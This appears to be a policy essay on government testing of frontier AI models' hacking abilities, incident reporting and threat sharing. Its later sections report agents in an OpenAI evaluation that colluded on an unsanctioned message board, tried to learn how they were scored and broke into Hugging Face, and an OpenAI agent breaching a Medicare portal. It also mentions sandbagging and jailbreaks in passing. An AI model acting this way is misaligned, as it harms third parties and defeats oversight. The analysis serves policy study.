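The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for ordinary office work, network management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software monitors the machines for signs of attack.

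Each model started on a computer with access to the network but without an account on the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the chief administrator account in the research group. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can sometimes log in to Windows systems with the hash alone. AISI gave the model only this goal and, unlike in easier ranges, had not planted a route for it to find. The model therefore had to test its own guesses about the defences and build or repair its own tools.

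| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the title presumably refers to the fastest run. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation, at least for this network.

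Models have also improved quickly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. Models solved Zero Energy within eight months of that.

AISI was unusually frank about the ways in which the test differed from a real attack. Most of the differences helped the models:

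| Condition in the test | What a real attacker would face | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI disabled the cyber safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and account bans | Makes misuse look easier |
| No human or AI team responded to alarms | Staff who may notice and shut the attacker out | Makes misuse look easier |
| Windows' Credential Guard, which protects stored passwords, was off | A further barrier on many well-run networks | Makes misuse look easier |
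| Software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Newer repairs, if the organisation installs them promptly | Makes misuse look easier |
| A router error let the model pose as a machine inside the network | Outer machines to break into first | Makes misuse look easier |
| No real users, old systems or cloud services | More weak points, but also cloud security tools | Could go either way |
| The model worked without human help | Nothing to stop a skilled person from steering it | Makes misuse look harder |

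An earlier report by the security company Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results need not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the router error let AISI's models skip some of the work.

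Irregular also measured how well the models avoided detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, only one point above GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved to 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding vulnerabilities. AISI's range had no security team, so its test did little to challenge the ability to avoid detection, which had improved least. Adding even a few alert defenders might change the result noticeably.

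### What the result means for misuse

Testing a model without safeguards indicates what could happen if the safeguards failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker may get past a refusal, but a complete break-in takes much more than one answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15 hours, which gives the developer many chances to detect an attack through monitoring.

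The cost matters more if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. An attacker with that budget could try many organisations and give up on the difficult ones, whereas a team of human experts has to choose its targets carefully. A real operation would cost more, because the price covers only the model's work on the range, but the comparison suggests why smaller organisations can no longer assume they are not worth a skilled attacker's time.

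OpenAI has two levels of concern for hacking ability, High and Critical. One way to reach Critical is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI believes its result supports the Critical rating for both models. The result fits the definition fairly closely, though recovering one password hash is a narrow goal, and critics can reasonably question how hardened the range was, since it had the router error and lacked Credential Guard.

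The result may be most useful to a government for the warning time it gives. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models matched the hacking performance of frontier models from about four months earlier (The Decoder, 2026). If that gap holds, criminals could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines by about March 2027. The gap may not hold, because the leading closed models had recently made unusually large gains and AISI had not yet tested the newest open ones. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre had good reason to tell organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

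The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so it gives no estimate of marginal risk. A cyber range also cannot measure how many people want to attack hospitals. Nor does it measure the risk of fraud or influence operations, for which much weaker models are good enough.

### Secrecy and the NSA's double role

American outsiders can't examine the NSA's benchmark in this way. If its test network had a faulty router, only people with security clearances could find out. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the NSA's director has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

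The charge is slightly too strong, because the order has the Treasury and CISA build the benchmark along with the NSA, and requires the director to consult several other officials. But all of them work for the same administration, and the director makes the final decision. The NSA also routinely breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to want early access to a model that is very good at hacking that has nothing to do with protecting the public.

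Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to Tucker. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers, and notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

The choice of trusted partners has commercial consequences too. A security company with early access to a covered model can find flaws in its customers' systems weeks before its competitors can. If the government doesn't publish its criteria, a company it turns down can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked connections.

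### Who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies".

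Anthropic appears to have complied. It offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of US organisations and did not give it to AISI, though it said it was working with the government to widen access. OpenAI evidently still cooperated with AISI at some stage, because the institute later tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled. All the published Zero Energy results are for OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

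The American request is partly reasonable, because each additional government with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target, and Washington can most easily protect its own networks. But the delay could leave allies too little time to prepare. If a comparable open model arrives after four months, a 30-day wait takes up about a quarter of the time British defenders would have. The United States also loses a second opinion from an institute that Bloomberg describes as the best-funded of its kind. Testing in parallel would avoid most of the delay, provided both governments could protect the model.

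AISI has little power over developers because they choose whether to give it access to their models. A British law that compelled access would apply most easily to models on sale in Britain, and a developer could respond by keeping a model out of the country.

### CAISSI's independence

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the White House's influence over CAISSI has grown. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

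CAISI needs more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its test reports, and Congress began asking why in August. The new reporting arrangement apparently came later, so it is unlikely to be the original cause. For outsiders, the lack of reports is a bigger problem than the arrangement. Publishing results and methods would let other researchers notice when a conclusion did not follow from the evidence, whoever the centre's staff answered to, and would give an honest centre a way to show that it is honest.

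### Outside assessors, published criteria and compulsory tests

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in assessors while keeping classification. The Defense Department would designate some federally funded research and development centres for this role. These centres are non-government institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work under long-term federal contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The designated centres would assess the tests, and government agencies would keep the final decision. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, works in a similar way.

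This would help catch technical errors such as the one in AISI's router, but it would do less about political pressure or the NSA's own interests. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so the assessors would be independent of the companies but not of the government. Adding assessors also takes time, and the whole testing period is at most 30 days.

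The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The manager of a regional power grid could then see whether the company qualified and what security it would need. This is the easier reform because the criteria need not reveal anything about the models or the benchmark.

Neither reform would affect a developer that declined to take part. The laws Microsoft proposed in its December white paper would, because they would let governments demand tests when a dangerous capability appeared. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have also pressed the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They addressed their letter to the director of national intelligence,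 Jay Clayton, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

A compulsory scheme would need rules on matters the executive order leaves vague, including which models to test, how long a test may take and what counts as failure. It would also need far more staff than CAISI has. Requiring tests that the government can't carry out promptly would delay honest developers without making anyone safer.

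### The case for voluntary and classified testing

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). A developer may show its unfinished models and their faults more readily to a tester that cannot punish it. Like company pledges, voluntary testing is also fast and flexible, since agencies designed the framework in two months and can change the test as soon as models outgrow it.

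Developers have practical reasons to volunteer as well. Morrison Foerster suggests that a company may gain credibility with the national security agencies and some influence over the choice of trusted partners. Federal contracts are another incentive. These incentives are probably strong for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which want the government as a customer. They are weaker for a developer that sells nothing to the government, or that expects testing to show that its model has alarming capabilities. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal to participate first among the possible gaps in the scheme.

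Mandatory testing would not close all of that gap either, because American law can't easily make Zhipu or Moonshot submit a model before publishing its parameters from China. As long as that is true, a long mandatory wait would delay American models without affecting some of the most easily misused ones. This is a good argument for keeping tests short, but a weaker one for letting American developers opt out, since a 30-day test is a small part of the time it takes to develop a frontier model.

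There are also good reasons to classify part of the benchmark. Test tasks may contain unpatched vulnerabilities, and a government may not want rivals to learn which attacks worry it most. Developers who knew the tasks could train a model on them, or train it to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the number of models tested, the broad abilities measured or the rules for choosing partners. AISI published its range's design, costs and faults without showing criminals how to carry out an attack, and the NSA could release at least that much about its tests.

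## Sharing threat information and reporting incidents

AISI's test measured what a model could do on a simulated network. Evidence of what people do with models in practice is spread across developers, the organisations under attack and intelligence agencies, and each has reasons to keep its information private.

### Between competing companies

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or hacking.

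Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share threat information through its confidential system. For example, if Microsoft's testers found a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, they could send it to the other members. OpenAI could then try it on its own models and, if it worked, train a classifier to block it. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses of shared material, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. OpenAI could not use the jailbreak to make its model more attractive to customers.

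The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used their information-sharing agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, and to write guidance and test questions for biology and cybersecurity requests that could be either innocent or dangerous. The forum says this led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the forum enforces it.

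The agreement doesn't cover fraud, ordinary influence operations, or developers outside the forum, such as xAI, Zhipu and Moonshot. The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in simulated abuse tests. These exchanges are a useful check on a company's own tests because a competitor has little reason to be lenient.

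### An espionage campaign, from detection to publication

Developers also report misuse to governments. The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, Anthropic describes roughly this sequence:

1. Mid-September: Anthropic detected the activity and opened an investigation.
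2. The next ten days: investigators worked out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.
3. 13 November: Anthropic published its findings and said it had improved its detection.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which China denied. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

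The organisations under attack learned that they urgently needed to search their networks. The authorities got evidence about a foreign group to compare with other intelligence. Everyone else had to wait about two months for a report, and it left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can look for in their own systems. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for this omission. Anthropic may have shared the indicators privately, but companies that didn't receive them could do little with the report.

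The group could switch to an open-weight model after the bans, so the notifications probably did more lasting good.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also addresses software flaws that nobody has exploited yet. It told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July 2026, working with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, check which ones are real, prioritize repairs and help distribute patches.

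Suppose two AI companies scan the same open-source program, which thousands of hospitals use, and report 2,000 suspected flaws. If 300 are duplicates and half of the rest are false alarms, 850 are real. If volunteers can repair 20 a week, they would need about ten months to repair them all, and during that time an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws. A clearinghouse could stop the companies from repeating each other's work and put the most dangerous flaws first. It would not add volunteers, but the companies' models could help write the patches.

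The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. No public record of the clearinghouse's work seems to have appeared since, so it is too early to judge whether it speeds up repairs.

### How a nuclear agency helped Anthropic

Governments sometimes have knowledge that companies need. Anthropic's staff can't easily judge which questions about nuclear physics would help someone build a bomb, because much of the relevant information is secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

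After a year of tests, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let it share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. Anthropic then ran generated test prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them and suggested changes. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company announced the result in August 2025.

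Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic didn't have to show the government its users' conversations, and the NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply the mix of prompts. If *h* is the share that were harmful, then

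1 − 0.052 × *h* = 0.962

so *h* is about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that makes roughly 220 harmful and 80 harmless. Getting 80 harmless prompts right is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of them would still have about a 9% chance of a perfect score. In real use, as with cloud providers' monitoring of small jobs, even a rate that low could produce mostly false alarms.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which another tool then identified as harmless by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know about it. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real users, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

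Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Other developers could then copy it, though only if the NNSA had time to work with them. The method should also suit biology and chemistry, where governments also have secret knowledge. It is less useful against fraud, because a bank's fraud department probably knows more than an intelligence agency about which messages deceive customers.

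### Reporting deadlines

Sharing of this kind is voluntary and continuous, whereas incident reporting is usually a legal duty that a particular event triggers. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both set deadlines for it:

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
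| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In California, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In an emergency, they must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police. European deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and it must report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. From January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report.

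The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a full analysis immediately. The EU code mostly avoids this problem by allowing a brief first report. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

The forum also wants narrow definitions, so that trivial reports don't crowd out serious ones. This is reasonable, but its members are among the companies that would have to report, and the definition in SB 53 seems very narrow. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The espionage campaign of 2025 would probably not have qualified.

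### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI knew by 30 June, a five-day deadline would have expired on 5 July and a 15-day deadline on 15 July. Australia heard more than six weeks after 15 July. The deadlines are therefore short enough, at least if OpenAI found out quickly.

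Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. It probably wasn't reportable under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the effects were minor. It fits the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better, but it is unclear whether that category covers an intrusion in Australia, perhaps by a model that was not on the European market. Even if both rules had applied, they would have required reports only to authorities in California and the EU. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

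A better rule would require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system directly, as well as its own regulator. Microsoft's December white paper proposes some of the arrangements this would require. Each country would name a contact point for severe incidents, and governments would agree on secure channels, common fields for incident reports and joint exercises. A developer that couldn't work out which Australian agency ran the portal could then call Australia's contact point.

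### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 26 August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

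Much of the system for dealing with misuse does not help in this case. The agents were running on OpenAI's own authority, so there was no customer to identify, no stolen credit card and no account to ban. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, but the main American hacking law requires intent, and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Threat intelligence about foreign groups would not have helped either. The useful evidence was in the agents' own messages and in records of their actions, so a developer needs to monitor its internal tests at least as closely as its customers.

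Other parts of threat sharing and incident reporting work regardless of intent. Hugging Face needed the same information as after a criminal attack: how the intruder got in, what it reached and whether it was still there. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes autonomous behaviour among its capabilities of concern, so OpenAI could have warned the other members that isolated agents might find ways to communicate. Reporting under the EU code likewise depends on whether a model caused serious harm, whatever its user wanted, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers tests before release.

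SB 53 is weaker on this point. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. The clause on models that deceive their developers might apply, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. OpenAI could argue that it had asked the agents to hack, and California could answer that OpenAI had not asked them to hack Hugging Face or to talk to one another in secret. A clearer law would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone told it to.

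### Weaknesses in encryption

Developers can also discover something dangerous that nobody has misused. In 2026 AI models found new ways to attack encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic published one set of results that July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attacks weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, but affected no system in use.

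Later findings were more sensitive. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough compute. The matter became public within about a week:

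| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies; eight technology companies support it |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research |
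| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| 8 December | The NSA says it is not slowing AI |

Anthropic questioned the new standards two days before the government told everyone to adopt them quickly, which made the sequence confusing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run", though the company considered its attack impractical. The private disclosures concerned different weaknesses in older systems. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods.

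The government also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), clarified part of this. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both will move their own systems to the new standards in the first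 half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. A company can often repair a program within weeks, and researchers can then safely publish the details. Replacing a form of encryption means changing it in browsers, bank cards and machines that nobody has updated for years, and the US government's deadline for replacing it in its own systems is 2030. Researchers might therefore have to keep the details secret for years. An early warning is still valuable without them, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

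### The reported request for a pause

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that the NSA asked the two companies to halt this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results, and that it was unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

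Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust modern encryption because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Mathematical discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America would not stop an adversary from making the same ones. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

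The best argument for pausing the search for weaknesses is that a spy can steal a laboratory's working attack without having to discover anything, and a pause limits what there is to steal. This is a good reason to protect the results heavily and perhaps to stop short of building a complete attack, but a weaker reason to stop the search, especially when open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. A pause of a few weeks to secure the work seems easy to justify, but a long one would mostly delay defenders in learning which systems to replace first.

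Nobody has published a legal order, and an informal request from an agency that decides which models count as dangerous may be hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and approvingly compares this to a "secret regulatory regime". A company that disagreed with a decision would have no obvious place to appeal, even if every decision was right.

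### Liability, competition law and trade secrets

Companies often fear that the information they share will be used against them in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's admission that it could have reacted sooner could help a plaintiff, so its lawyers may advise it to disclose less about future incidents.

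Microsoft proposes separating the mandatory reporting of critical incidents from the protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum also wants to ensure that sharing a warning doesn't automatically trigger a duty to report an incident. Legal protection should cover sharing but not the harm. If a company tells its competitors about a jailbreak, a court could refuse to treat the message as evidence of negligence, while still letting victims sue over what the company did before or afterwards. Without that limit, a company could prevent an embarrassing fact from being used against it in court by sharing it.

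Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate on matters such as prices. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk, and in 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. An agreement by six companies to delay their next models would be much riskier, even if they did it for safety. The forum's narrow categories help because lawyers can approve a type of information in advance. Congress could also explicitly protect this sharing, as a 2015 law did for technical signs of cyberattacks. That law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and it wasn't written for jailbreaks or biological test results.

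Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. A description of how Anthropic detects distillation would help OpenAI protect itself, but it would also reveal something about how Anthropic's systems work. Limits on how recipients use the information reduce the risk, although a company would struggle to prove that a competitor had broken them. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries. That seems a fair compromise if the summaries contain enough detail for other developers to learn from.

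### Governments that collect flaws

Governments want software flaws fixed, but their intelligence agencies also use them to spy. The NSA kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of a tool that exploited the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it against computers without the patch, including many in British hospitals.

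The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or withhold it. Officials published the rules in 2017, but they make individual decisions in secret. The NSA takes part in both that process and the new clearinghouse, so an AI company that reports 850 flaws may be giving a spy agency ways into other people's computers until the flaws are fixed.

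In the cryptography case, the NSA behaved better than this history might suggest. It warned the public within months and urged people to move to encryption that should be harder for everyone to break, including the NSA. But the public can't check whether it disclosed everything it learned.

One safeguard would let companies tell the software's maintainers about a flaw at the same time as they tell the government, or after a short fixed delay. The clearinghouse could also publish how many flaws it received, how many it passed on and how long that took. These numbers wouldn't help an attacker. Goldwasser wants independent cryptographers involved alongside the AI companies and security agencies when the flaw is in the mathematics itself. A few of them, bound to secrecy, could check whether the danger was as great or as small as the government said.
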